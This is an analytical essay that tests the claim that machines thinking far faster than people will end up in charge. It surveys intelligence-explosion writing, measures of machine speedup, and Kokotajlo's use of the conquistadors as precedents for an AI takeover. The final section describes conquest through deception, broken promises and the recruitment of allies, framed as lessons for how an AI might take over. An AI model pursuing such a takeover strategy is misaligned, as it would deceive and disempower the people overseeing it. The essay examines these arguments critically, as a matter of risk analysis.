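# Predicting the consequences of machines that think faster than people

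## The claim that faster machine thinking will have foreseeable results

Many arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) begin with speed. Electronic parts work far faster than nerve cells, so a machine that could think as a person does could presumably do the same thinking in much less time. Writers then predict that science will advance much faster, human workers will become too slow to employ, and machines will take over decision-making, and they often give a date.

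A short version of the claim is "Within a few years machines will think ten thousand times faster than people, and history shows that whoever thinks faster ends up in charge." This sentence is a composite written as a sample to examine. No particular author holds all of it, but each part has real precedents.

The sample claim contains four assertions. The first is a speed, "ten thousand times", which somebody could measure after deciding which kind of thinking to time and which people to compare it with. The second is an inference from history, that faster thinkers have tended to win. The third is a consequence, that machines will be "in charge", which might mean that they have the last word over armies and budgets, or only that managers have stopped overruling the software. The fourth is a date, "within a few years", which doesn't specify a year. Readers could easily take this date to cover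 the machines taking charge, but it applies only to the speed, and the claim gives no date for the consequence.

Some of these parts could be true while others are false. A pocket calculator does sums far faster than any accountant but has no authority over anyone. Machines might also come to run a great deal while thinking at roughly human speed, simply because they are cheap. Or everything might happen as described, but thirty years late. The full claim is also less likely than any one part. Someone who gives each of the four parts an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, is left with about a 41% chance for the full claim (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41).

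### Where such claims come from

The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing argued that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places his argument near the start of a timeline of similar ones.

I. J. Good, another British mathematician, gave the argument its classic form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the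 first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. Speed plays a limited part in his argument. In the extracts on organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* page, Good allows computers a pulse rate perhaps a million times that of the brain, but still concludes that an ultraintelligent machine would probably have to do a huge number of things in parallel.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) models a similar idea mathematically. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, estimated that a few thousand computer scientists were halving the cost of computing every four years. If machines can join that research, the research community grows and computing gets cheaper faster. Each dollar then buys more machine researchers, who make computing cheaper still. In the model, the community's growth comes to depend on the square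 of its size, so its size reaches infinity at a finite date. If each year's spending is enough, at the starting price, to buy machines equal to a tenth of the original community, that date is about eleven years away.

Solomonoff did not believe the infinite result. He wrote that such results usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he instead estimated growth of at least a hundredfold over the eleven years. He thought even that would be like receiving a century's advances, including relativity, the airplane, the fusion bomb and the laser, in a single year. The extra thinking in his model comes mostly from having more thinkers, none of which needs to be fast.

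In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the name "singularity" for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is about four years away. He imagined a mind a million times faster than its keepers, but he called mere fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand dog years, would produce any human insight.

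The philosopher Nick Bostrom treated speed as a separate subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a system that can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes the two other forms Bostrom distinguishes: a large number of lesser minds working together, and a mind that can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. The book also includes the ten-thousand-fold figure, in a passage about a copied brain that runs at that rate and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. Milan (2024) reprints the passage in *On the potential of superfast minds*. In an earlier short essay, also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) appealed to the past, arguing that humanity owes its dominant position to its brains and not to its muscles or teeth.

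Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, come closest to the sample claim. The website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a page, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, that contains both the ten-thousand-fold figure and an argument from history, using the Spanish conquistadors as its example. But they could not endorse the sample claim as written, because they credit history's winners with advantages in science, technology and planning, and say nothing there about the winners having thought faster. They also give no date. Elsewhere on the site, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, they describe the timing as a "hard call" of a kind they don't claim to be able to make.

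### What kind of prediction is it?

Predictions come in several forms, and a listener who mistakes one for another will judge the speaker by the wrong standard. For example, a builder who wants to pour concrete on Tuesday might ask about the weather.

A specific forecast is a statement that a named event will happen by a stated date. An example is "At least a hundredth of an inch of rain will fall on your site on Tuesday," which you can check with a rain gauge by Wednesday morning.

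A probability forecast attaches a number between 0 and 1 to a defined event. The US National Weather Service issues these routinely, and *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that its "30 percent" is the chance that at least a hundredth of an inch falls at a particular point over a particular period. The builder hears about the same event as before, now with a number attached, but the forecast has to be tested differently. Whether it rains on a single Tuesday cannot prove the 30 percent right or wrong. One has to collect a long run of such forecasts and see whether rain followed about three times in ten.

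A scenario is a connected account of one way events could go, given without claiming that they will. A builder might imagine, for example, that the crew starts pouring concrete at nine, a storm arrives at ten, the plastic sheeting is at another site, and the slab is ruined by noon. The story is useful even without a likelihood, because it prompts someone to fetch the sheeting. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' panel on climate change, similarly defines scenarios as coherent and plausible descriptions of a possible future with no likelihoods attached, and calls descriptions that include likelihoods "probabilistic futures".

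The sample claim is worded like a specific forecast, saying that machines "will" think faster, with no "may" and no percentage. But it gives no year and no way to measure being "in charge". The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has run forecasting tournaments, described this pattern among pundits in a class that Edge (2015) published. A pundit describes something vivid and the audience hears a prediction, but the pundit has specified no conditions, time frame or likelihood, so nobody can assess its accuracy.

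Changing a single verb can turn a possibility into a forecast. In 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* printed an article in which the economist Robin Hanson wrote that he expected the economy to go through an upheaval more dramatic than the industrial revolution. Hanson noted on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that his last draft had said only that the economy "may" go through one.

An outcome prediction specifies where a process ends but not how it gets there, while a path prediction specifies the steps that lead to the end. Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates the difference with a friend who drives you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction you have no idea whether the car will turn left or right, yet you are confident that you will arrive. An astronomer predicts where the planets will be next year by running a model of the solar system forward step by step, but you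 predict your arrival without knowing the steps. You rely instead on knowing that your friend wants you to catch your flight, drives competently and knows the streets. If you lose confidence in any of that, you should lose confidence in arriving.

Outcome and path predictions can each take any of the forms in the builder example. "We will be at the airport by noon" is an outcome prediction and a specific forecast. "There is a 60 percent chance that we take the ring road" is a path prediction with a probability. "Whoever thinks faster ends up in charge" is an outcome prediction, because it leaves open whether the faster thinker takes charge by purchase, by invitation or by force. That need not be a weakness if outcomes are easier to predict than paths. Bostrom has gone further than most in this direction, saying in The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) that the very long-term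 future of humanity "may be relatively easy to predict".

### How much can anyone know in advance?

Writers on this subject disagree about how much can be predicted. Vinge thought we know next to nothing about what follows the arrival of superhuman minds, since all our models come from a world in which humans were the most intelligent beings; he wrote of an "opaque wall across the future". Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the end is clear even though the route is not. As AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) relates, they compare the situation to playing a strong chess program, which everybody can predict will win even though nobody can predict its moves. Hanson argues that machine minds would still work, trade and pay rent, so ordinary economics still applies and yields quite detailed forecasts. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he derived an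 economy that doubles in weeks or months instead of fifteen years, with fast machine minds in "key positions of authority". Others think only ranges and scenarios are defensible, because nobody knows enough about a poorly understood system to justify a single confident forecast. The IPCC makes the general case for scenarios in its report on future emissions. For AI, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a range in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can do nine in ten office and professional jobs to AI that plainly outclasses the best human minds in nine fields out of ten, giving a 25 percent chance of less than a year, a 50 percent chance of less than four years, and a 75 percent chance of less than ten.

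Much of this depends on what carries over from the world we know. Hanson assumes that supply and demand will still apply. Yudkowsky and Soares assume much less, only that a very capable mind with goals tends to reach them, but as a result they can say much less about what the world looks like along the way. If Vinge is right that the old models fail, neither assumption is certain. The sample claim predicts both the years and what follows, so it needs more support than the claims of Vinge, who would predict only the years, or of Yudkowsky and Soares, who will predict only what follows.

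An assessment of the claim can start with the speed, since the rest depends on it. A figure such as "ten thousand times faster" has to specify the task, because the speed of electronic switching may be a poor guide to the time needed to draft a treaty. The next thing to check is the appeal to history, because even an accurate speed gives no one power unless faster thinking tends to bring it. Old conquests are hard to use as evidence for that, since the winners had ships, steel and diseases as well as plans, and no one measured how fast they thought. Chess and financial trading are better test cases because people have measured both the speed and the result, but both are narrow. A new drug or a power station also needs experiments, deliveries and permits, which take time however quickly anyone thinks, so the next step is to estimate how much of a whole project faster thinking would shorten.

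That should come before asking which outcomes an observer could foresee without knowing the steps, and whether the evidence supports a specific forecast, a probability or only a scenario. The date is best left until last, because it is subject to all the earlier uncertainties and because even people who build new technologies have a poor record of predicting when they will arrive. MIRI's *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* cites Wilbur Wright, who told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it.

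## Working out what is faster, and by how much

A speedup factor is how many times faster a machine does a piece of thinking than a person does. It is the person's time divided by the machine's. If an accountant spends six hours on a tax return and a program spends six minutes, the factor is sixty. The hard part is deciding what to time. For one ordinary office assignment, figures from 2025 and 2026 give correctly calculated factors from 1.1 to about two million, depending on what is timed.

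### The arithmetic behind ten thousand

On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares get their figure by comparing the parts of a computer with the parts of a brain. A transistor, the tiny switch inside a chip, can turn on and off billions of times a second. A neuron signals in spikes, which are brief electrical pulses, and they put the fastest neurons at a hundred spikes a second. With a round billion for the transistor, the raw ratio is ten million. They then allow a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of each spike:

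1,000,000,000 switches a second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike ÷ 100 spikes a second = 10,000

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a pulse whose strength changes a thousand times along its route, an allowance they think is very generous. They make it because a simpler device, which treats every neuron as either firing or silent and uses fixed circuits to work out which neurons fire next, would run at full transistor speed but probably couldn't do a brain's work, since spikes differ in strength and timing. They concede that it also couldn't learn. The allowance covers only passing a spike along. Working out whether a neuron should fire takes more computation. They know of no scientific consensus on how much, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand further switches in series.

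They present the result only as a lower bound on the speed physics permits. Transistors that already exist show that human-style thinking could run at least this fast, once somebody knows how to build a machine that does it. They don't predict how many switches a faithful copy of a neuron would need, and they don't claim that any existing AI thinks at this rate. The sample claim presents what they call possible as something that will happen.

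Even as a bound, the figure depends heavily on the firing rate assumed for neurons. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a typical range of 1 to 100 firings a second, while a commenter who works on AI chips prefers about a thousand. With the same transistors and the same allowance, the speedup factor is 1,000 at a thousand firings a second and a million at one firing a second.

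The post's main objection to treating clock speed as thinking speed is that a chip does nothing useful in one tick of its clock. Its example is the Nvidia A100, a processor that ticks up to 1.41 billion times a second. Fetching data from the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350. Language models work by multiplying large grids of numbers, and with all the delays, the chip needs at least about 4.5 microseconds for any such multiplication. One big enough to use the chip efficiently takes around 100 microseconds. A typical model has perhaps 100 layers with at least two multiplications in each, and every multiplication has to wait for the one before. Two hundred of them take 20 milliseconds and produce one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. That is 50 tokens a second, or about 28 million ticks per token.

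The chip engineer in the comments thinks a different machine could get closer to the transistor's own pace. If every connection in the network had its own multiplier, a model might run a million times faster than a brain. For a model the size of GPT-3.5, this would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, the A100's successor. A critic replied that a much bigger network built this way would spread over kilometres, where the speed of light alone would limit the clock to about 300,000 ticks a second. The engineer answered that designers could split the work among thousands of chips, but granted that nobody would bother, because slower machines that share their hardware earn more money. The book's figure may well be right about what physics allows, but a forecast for the next few years needs evidence about machines that people are building.

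### Timing one job four ways

The comparison is easier on real assignments. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected work from professionals in 44 occupations, mostly files such as documents, spreadsheets and slides, and had other experts compare unlabelled human and machine versions. Human experts reported taking an average of 404 minutes on each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, and reviewers checked those reports.

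The book's figure is based on component speed, which gives a speedup of 10,000 for every assignment because the calculation includes nothing about the task. By that measure, the machine would finish this one in 2.4 seconds.

Serial speed is how fast one chain of thought runs, each step waiting for the one before. For a language model the natural unit is tokens per second. The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* clocked that model, the strongest that Anthropic offers to the public, at 103 tokens a second in November 2026. A commenter on the LessWrong post reckons that 50 tokens make about 20 words and that a quick typist manages one word a second. On that conversion the model writes about 41 words a second, for a speedup factor of about 40. (A more usual rule of thumb, three words to four tokens, would nearly double it.)

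Faster hardware raises this speed. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service that runs the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model at up to 750 tokens a second, or about 300 words. That is up to 14 times the standard speed, which puts the standard speed at about 54 tokens a second, so the LessWrong estimate of 50 was still close for ordinary service in August 2026. The fast service runs on Cerebras chips. According to Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026), ordinary processors spend most of their time moving the model's numbers in and out of memory for each token, and a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer can hold those numbers in place.

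Small models can go faster still. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that Nvidia's new Groq 3 LPX rack reached 3,431 tokens a second on Gemma 4 31B, a model small enough to fit inside one rack, while serving a single request at a time. Nvidia also showed 10,996 tokens a second on stage. Assuming the office assignment takes about 27,000 tokens, that rate would finish it in about 2.4 seconds, so existing hardware can produce text roughly fast enough to match the ten-thousand-fold figure. However, a model that small may not be able to do the assignment properly.

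The hardware can affect speed more than the model does. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* describes a test in which one provider returned a 500-token answer from Kimi K2.6 in 5.6 seconds, roughly 57 times faster than the slowest provider running the same model. Customers can also pay for more speed. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges double per token for up to 2.5 times the speed.

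Typing speed is a poor measure of thinking speed, though. A person who takes 404 minutes to write a memo isn't typing the whole time, and their silent reasoning can't be counted in tokens. Timing the whole task avoids this problem, and it often ranks models differently than token speed does. Claude Fable 5.2 produces tokens about twice as fast as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists at 45 to 49 tokens a second. Yet with both at their highest effort setting, Fable takes 44.1 minutes per task on the firm's benchmark and Astra takes 19.2, because Fable writes about five times as many tokens. A model can also finish sooner by writing less. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports a score 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra's on a newer version of GDPval, with 22% fewer output tokens.

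Patwardhan and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 a speedup factor of 90 on the 404-minute assignment, which cuts it to about four and a half minutes. GPT-5 is a 2025 model. The 2026 tests have no human time for comparison, but they do show the effect of faster hardware. When Cerebras ran GDPval tasks on GPT-5.6 Sol at both speeds, the faster mode produced tokens up to 14 times faster but finished the work only 5.6 times faster, presumably because some of the time went on things like opening files and running programs. The same gain would cut GPT-5's four and a half minutes to 48 seconds, about 500 times faster than the human time.

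All this assumes that somebody uses the result unread. Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out the time for an expert who checks the machine's version and redoes the job if it falls short. Checking took 109 minutes on average. The graders preferred GPT-5's version in 39% of comparisons, so in the other 61% the expert starts over:

4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That makes the speedup factor 404 ÷ 360, or 1.12. Cutting the machine's share from four and a half minutes to 48 seconds would raise the factor only to 1.13. Improving the drafts would help far more. If every draft were good enough to keep, the factor would be about 3.6, and models have improved a lot since GPT-5. The calculation also understates the machine's benefit in some respects. It leaves out the time spent checking the human's version, which offices usually check as well, and it treats every draft that loses the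 comparison as useless, although graders most often rated GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable.

Throughput is how much thinking all copies of a system do together in an hour. Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a page of benchmark results, lists 288 processors running the DeepSeek R1 model at 2,494,310 tokens a second across all requests. At 27,000 tokens per assignment, they would complete about 92 assignments a second, as many as 2.2 million experts working without a break. The 2.2 million figure depends on the size of the installation Nvidia tested. Doubling the number of processors would double the figure without making any copy think faster.

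| Measure, for one 404-minute assignment | Machine | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|
| Component speed | a billion switches a second, a thousand per spike | 10,000 |
| Serial speed, ordinary service | Claude Fable 5.2, about 41 words a second | about 40 |
| Serial speed, fast hardware | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, about 300 words a second | about 300 |
| Whole task, draft only | GPT-5, 4.5 minutes | 90 |
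| Whole task, draft only, fast hardware | estimate, 48 seconds | about 500 |
| Whole task, with checking and redoing | GPT-5 plus an expert, 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| Throughput | 288 processors, about 92 assignments a second | about 2.2 million |

People often confuse serial speed with throughput, since both are measured in tokens per second. The NVIDIA result averages about 8,700 tokens a second per processor, which a reader could mistake for the speed of one very fast mind. If each user sees a hundred tokens a second, the processor is more like 87 minds running at ordinary speed. Engineers often have to trade serial speed against throughput. The Groq rack reached its record by serving one request at a time, which wastes capacity that could serve many.

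A large enough team can look like a fast individual from outside. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes a team of 1,000 Fable 5.2 agents that took 30 hours to rewrite the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer can check. If the work was divided perfectly, one agent would have needed 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years. A team can speed up a long proof because it breaks into many smaller results that different agents can handle at once. Adding agents would not speed up an argument in which every step depends on the one before.

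The right measure depends on the prediction. Serial speed or task time suits a prediction that machines will react before a person can step in. Throughput is better for predicting how much research the world will produce, and the LessWrong post recommends it for judging the effect of AI in general. The post puts a brain at roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, about the same as one H100, and so all eight billion people at 8 × 10^24. It accepts that machine thinking would have become faster "in some important sense" if the world's AI passed that total many times over. The sample claim is about how fast machines think, and the measured factors for a single machine on this assignment range from about 40 to 500.

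### Speed and quality

A speedup factor means little unless the machine can do the task. Vinge's sped-up dog does what dogs do much faster, but it has no speedup factor for proving theorems, because it never finishes a proof and so there is no time to use in the calculation. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, makes the converse point that people are more intelligent than dogs without being any faster. A claim such as "machines will think ten thousand times faster" implicitly applies the figure to every task, including those the machines can't do.

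Bostrom's speed superintelligence must, by definition, match people at everything. His example of a copied brain meets this requirement because a faithful copy has the original's abilities at any speed. A language model might not. It may be excellent at contract law and poor at reading a floor plan, so its speed at the first can't be used to predict its performance at the second. Most of the difficulty in building a speed superintelligence is in matching the full range of human abilities, and faster chips don't solve that problem.

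People often can't make up for missing skill with extra thinking time. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on research into human expertise, including studies of firefighters. Novices typically weigh every option carefully, but often do badly anyway because they don't know which facts matter. An experienced firefighter recognises a garage fire as a familiar kind of fire and knows at once what to do. A novice who thought a thousand times faster would consider the wrong facts sooner, but still wouldn't know which ones matter.

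Patwardhan and colleagues found the same thing in machines when they timed four OpenAI models. GPT-4o, the oldest, was the fastest at 327 times human speed, followed by o4-mini at 186, o3 at 161 and GPT-5 at 90. The order reversed once an expert had to check the work and redo the failures. With GPT-5, the expert worked at 1.12 times the speed of working alone, the best result of the four, but with GPT-4o at only 0.87 times. GPT-4o's drafts beat the human's in only one comparison in eight.

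Still, speed and quality aren't wholly separate, because a fast machine can use the time it saves to improve its answer. GPT-6 Astra has five effort settings and produces tokens at nearly the same rate on all of them, so more time means more thinking. In the Artificial Analysis tests, it scored 43 at the lowest setting, taking 3.1 minutes per task, and 55 at the second highest, taking 9.4 minutes. Roughly doubling the time to 19.2 minutes added only two more points, so the returns were falling quickly, at least on these tasks.

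Hutter explains why more computing must sometimes stop improving results. Many algorithms give better answers with more computing, and a few reach the best possible answer if the computing is unlimited. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, and once a player knows it, thinking faster only produces the same moves sooner. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but finding it would take more computing than anyone could ever have, so extra thinking can still improve play. Nobody knows how much extra thinking could improve results in diplomacy or biology. Hutter doubts that people are anywhere near the limit, but admits that it can't be ruled out.

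### Faster than whom?

A speedup factor also has to be measured relative to someone. Hutter imagines a society of minds living in a simulated world inside a computer. The owner installs better hardware, and everything in the simulation, including the minds and their clocks, now runs a thousand times faster. The inhabitants notice nothing, because their thoughts keep the same pace relative to everything around them. They could tell only if they could see the outside world, where people would seem slower, "but not dumber", as Hutter puts it. To people outside, the society would speed up until nobody could follow it, and it might eventually look like noise.

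Bostrom imagines a mind that runs ten thousand times faster than a human one. In the passage that Milan reprints, a friend drops a teacup and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet over several hours, with time to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is a little too long, since a cup falls one metre in under half a second, which would seem like about an hour and a quarter to the fast mind. The scene is remarkable because of the difference in speed between the mind and its friend. If the friend ran at the same speed, both would see the cup fall slowly.

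The effects also depend on whether the mind or its surroundings speed up. If only the mind gets faster, Hutter points out, it has more time to reflect on each thing it sees but learns less from the world per hour of its own thinking. If only its surroundings get faster, it learns more between decisions but has less time to think about each one. Hutter gives the example of colleagues who reply slowly. Speeding them up would raise your output, and would feel to you the same as slowing yourself down.

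Whether a machine is "ten thousand times faster than people" depends on which people are meant and what equipment they have. GPT-5.6 Sol's fast mode drafts hundreds of times faster than a lawyer working alone, but a lawyer who uses the same service can draft just as fast. The remaining gap is mostly the time the lawyer takes to read the draft and decide whether to sign it.

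## Testing the argument that history favours the faster thinker

The sample claim says history shows that "whoever thinks faster ends up in charge". The argument behind it is easier to test when written out in steps:

1. Groups with modest advantages in knowledge and planning have repeatedly come to dominate other groups.
2. Thinking much faster is an advantage of the same kind, only larger.
3. So machines that think much faster than people would come to dominate people.

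Yudkowsky and Soares state something close to the opening premise on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and add that the groups in question did not differ significantly in brain size or architecture. They think this strengthens their case, because if people with the same brains could open up such gaps, a mind with a better brain should open up a bigger one. But it also means that history contains no direct test of the sample claim, since no human group thought faster, neuron for neuron, than the group it conquered. The argument brings in speed only by analogy, through the premise that it is an advantage "of the same kind", and depends mostly on that premise. The word "repeatedly" is a smaller weakness, since something can happen repeatedly and still be rare.

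### Three small forces against large empires

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three expeditions of the early 1500s in detail. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo offered them as counterexamples to the view that an AI starting with few resources would need godlike technology, and more strength than the rest of the world combined, to take over.

Hernán Cortés landed on the Mexican coast in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He got into Tenochtitlan, the island capital of more than 200,000 people, and took the emperor hostage. His expedition was illegal, and when a Spanish force twice its size came to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The Aztecs drove him out in the summer of 1520. He returned the next year with a far larger army,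 nearly all of it native, and took the city.

Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532, just as a civil war over the throne was ending. He promised the new emperor, Atahualpa, that he came in peace, then ambushed the emperor's retinue at Cajamarca and captured him. Pizarro collected a ransom that the economic historian Philip Hoffman (2015), in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, puts at 13 tons of silver and over 6 tons of gold, then executed Atahualpa anyway. When the Incas rebelled in 1536, 190 Spaniards in Cuzco held out for a year against an army of more than 100,000.

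In 1506, Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, helped his king plan to seize the ports that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and his enemies also had gunpowder, sometimes more than he did. Kokotajlo overstates his success by saying that he had completed the plan by 1513. One of the ports he wanted was Aden, at the mouth of the Red Sea, which he attacked that year and failed to take. He secured Hormuz, which controls the Persian Gulf, only in 1515.

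| Year and place | Europeans | Local allies | Opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1507, Hormuz | 460 | none recorded | 30,000 | Portuguese victory, but no lasting hold until 1515 |
| 1511, Malacca | 1,500 | 800 | 20,000 | Portuguese take the city |
| 1513, Aden | 1,700 | 800 | unknown | Portuguese fail |
| 1521, Tenochtitlan | about 1,000 | 80,000 to 200,000 | 80,000 to 300,000 | Spaniards and allies take the city |
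| 1532, Cajamarca | 167 or 168 | none | 5,000 to 6,000 | Spaniards capture the emperor |

Kokotajlo attributes the victories to both technology and what he calls strategic and diplomatic cunning. The technology was better but not overwhelmingly so. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but people in armour could still die and the gunpowder ran short. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they knew the country better. He thinks they would have lacked the Spaniards' skill at judging whom to befriend, when they could get away with breaking a promise, and how to talk their way out of a hopeless position. He offers this as a non-expert's guess.

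Kokotajlo attributes the conquistadors' cunning to experience. The Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports along the African coast, and the Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands. After further reading, he reported in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, while the Incas had no idea what had happened to the Aztecs.

An advantage of that sort has little to do with speed. If Atahualpa's advisers had thought a hundred times faster than Pizarro, they would have had the equivalent of months to consider each of his messages. They knew about deception, so they might well have considered that he was planning an ambush. But they would still have had no news from Mexico. In Kokotajlo's reading, the Aztecs did learn quickly how to fight the Spaniards, but they did so by losing battles. Faster thinkers might have learned more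 from each defeat, but they would still have needed defeats to learn from.

Kokotajlo acknowledges that an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over the world, but writes that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage". The analogy between speed and the conquistadors' cunning holds only if this is true, and we can't tell from the conquests whether it is.

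### Disease and local allies

Smallpox and measles, rather than cunning, may explain the European conquest of the Americas. Noble David Cook's *Born to die* (1998) argues that disease, not the sword, enabled a handful of Europeans to conquer the continents. Alistair Hennessy's *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors* (1993) calls disease "the key factor". It cites estimates that the population of Mexico fell from 25 million in 1512 to 1.9 million by 1580, and that of Peru from 10 million in 1530 to 1.5 million by 1590. If disease was the main cause, the conquests provide very little evidence about the value of thinking, whatever its speed.

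Several readers objected that disease had helped the conquerors. Kokotajlo replied that it didn't help Albuquerque, because the peoples around the Indian Ocean had already been exposed to the same illnesses. He added that if a small force beat a region ten thousand times its size after disease had removed 90% of the region's strength, it still beat the equivalent of a region a thousand times its size. His critics answered that a society that loses nine people in ten keeps less than a tenth of its power, because its chain of command breaks down, many of the survivors are ill or nursing others, and nobody brings in the harvest.

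Kokotajlo conceded a caveat to his conclusion, "In times of chaos & disruption, at least," but withdrew the caveat after reading three long history books. Before starting the first, a 1,400-page work from the nineteenth century, he wrote that he was 80% confident he would conclude that Cortés had more than a one-in-ten chance of winning without smallpox. He later marked this prediction correct, mainly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico through the captive emperor for several months before the disease arrived. Writing predictions down first is a good guard against reading one's own theory into the facts, but Kokotajlo was predicting his own opinion and judged the result himself.

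Hoffman's evidence is more independent, and on the whole it supports Kokotajlo. Smallpox struck Tenochtitlan at the end of 1520 and killed the king, but it also killed Cortés's allies, and enough Aztec warriors survived that he had to fight a three-month siege. Much of the fall in population came later. According to a demographic analysis Hoffman cites, the native population would have recovered if it had suffered only the epidemics. The conquest prevented recovery because people fled the fighting and the Spaniards forced survivors to work far from their families. Hoffman also reports doubts that smallpox reached the Incas before Pizarro did. People from China, Japan and the Middle East had the same immunity as Europeans, so immunity can't explain why the conquerors were European.

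That is enough to reject disease as the whole explanation, but the caveat still applies because Pizarro arrived as the Inca civil war was ending, whatever had started it.

Another problem is whether the conquests were Spanish at all, given the role of local allies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards were about 1% of the army that took Tenochtitlan. Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* that the native peoples saw the war as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part. The political scientist Jason Sharman makes a broader argument in his article *Myths of military revolution*. He holds that European expansion before the Industrial Revolution owed little to new weapons and tactics, and that it depended on local support and, above all, on the Europeans' deference towards strong non-Western states.

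Kokotajlo treats the allies as part of his explanation. In a 2020 talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described conquest as persuading people to obey you. A conqueror starts small, and each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so he never has to beat everyone at once. This seems right about Mexico, and it makes the opening premise easier to believe. But it also means that the outcome depended heavily on the victims' politics. Cortés could recruit an army because many of the Aztecs' subjects already resented paying them tribute, and the same cunning would have achieved much less without that resentment.

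### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo expected people to accuse him of cherry-picking, and replied that three such conquerors from one small region in one generation could hardly be a coincidence. He had also known about Cortés and Pizarro first, guessed that there would be similar stories from around the same time, and found Albuquerque when he went looking. That is some evidence of a pattern, although anyone who searches for successful conquerors will find some. He added that the conquistadors hadn't had "many failed attempts and a few successes". When somebody at the talk asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died.

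Macmillan's *Unsuccessful Attempts to Secure New World Riches*, a list from a history textbook, names five Spanish leaders who failed in North America alone. Calusa fighters killed Juan Ponce de León in Florida in 1521. Sickness and hostile neighbours ended the settlement that Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón founded in Georgia in 1526. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico, was shipwrecked off Texas in 1528. Hernando de Soto went looking for "another Peru" in 1539 and died on the way, and Francisco Vásquez de Coronado unsuccessfully searched the Great Plains from 1540. Even Pizarro succeeded only on his third expedition to Peru, according to History Hit's *Who Were the Conquistadors?*. The World History Encyclopedia notes that few conquistadors made the fortunes they came for.

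Some of these men found no empire to conquer, which is Kokotajlo's point. But Hennessy describes wars in which the Spaniards knew whom they wanted to subdue and couldn't do it. The Araucanians of southern Chile held out until the 1880s. The nomadic Chichimecs of northern Mexico fought a forty-year war, which the Spaniards failed to win and ended by conciliation. The conquest of Yucatán also took forty years. In the jungles, where horses were useless and there was no room to swing a sword, poisoned arrows and ambushes defeated one expedition after another.

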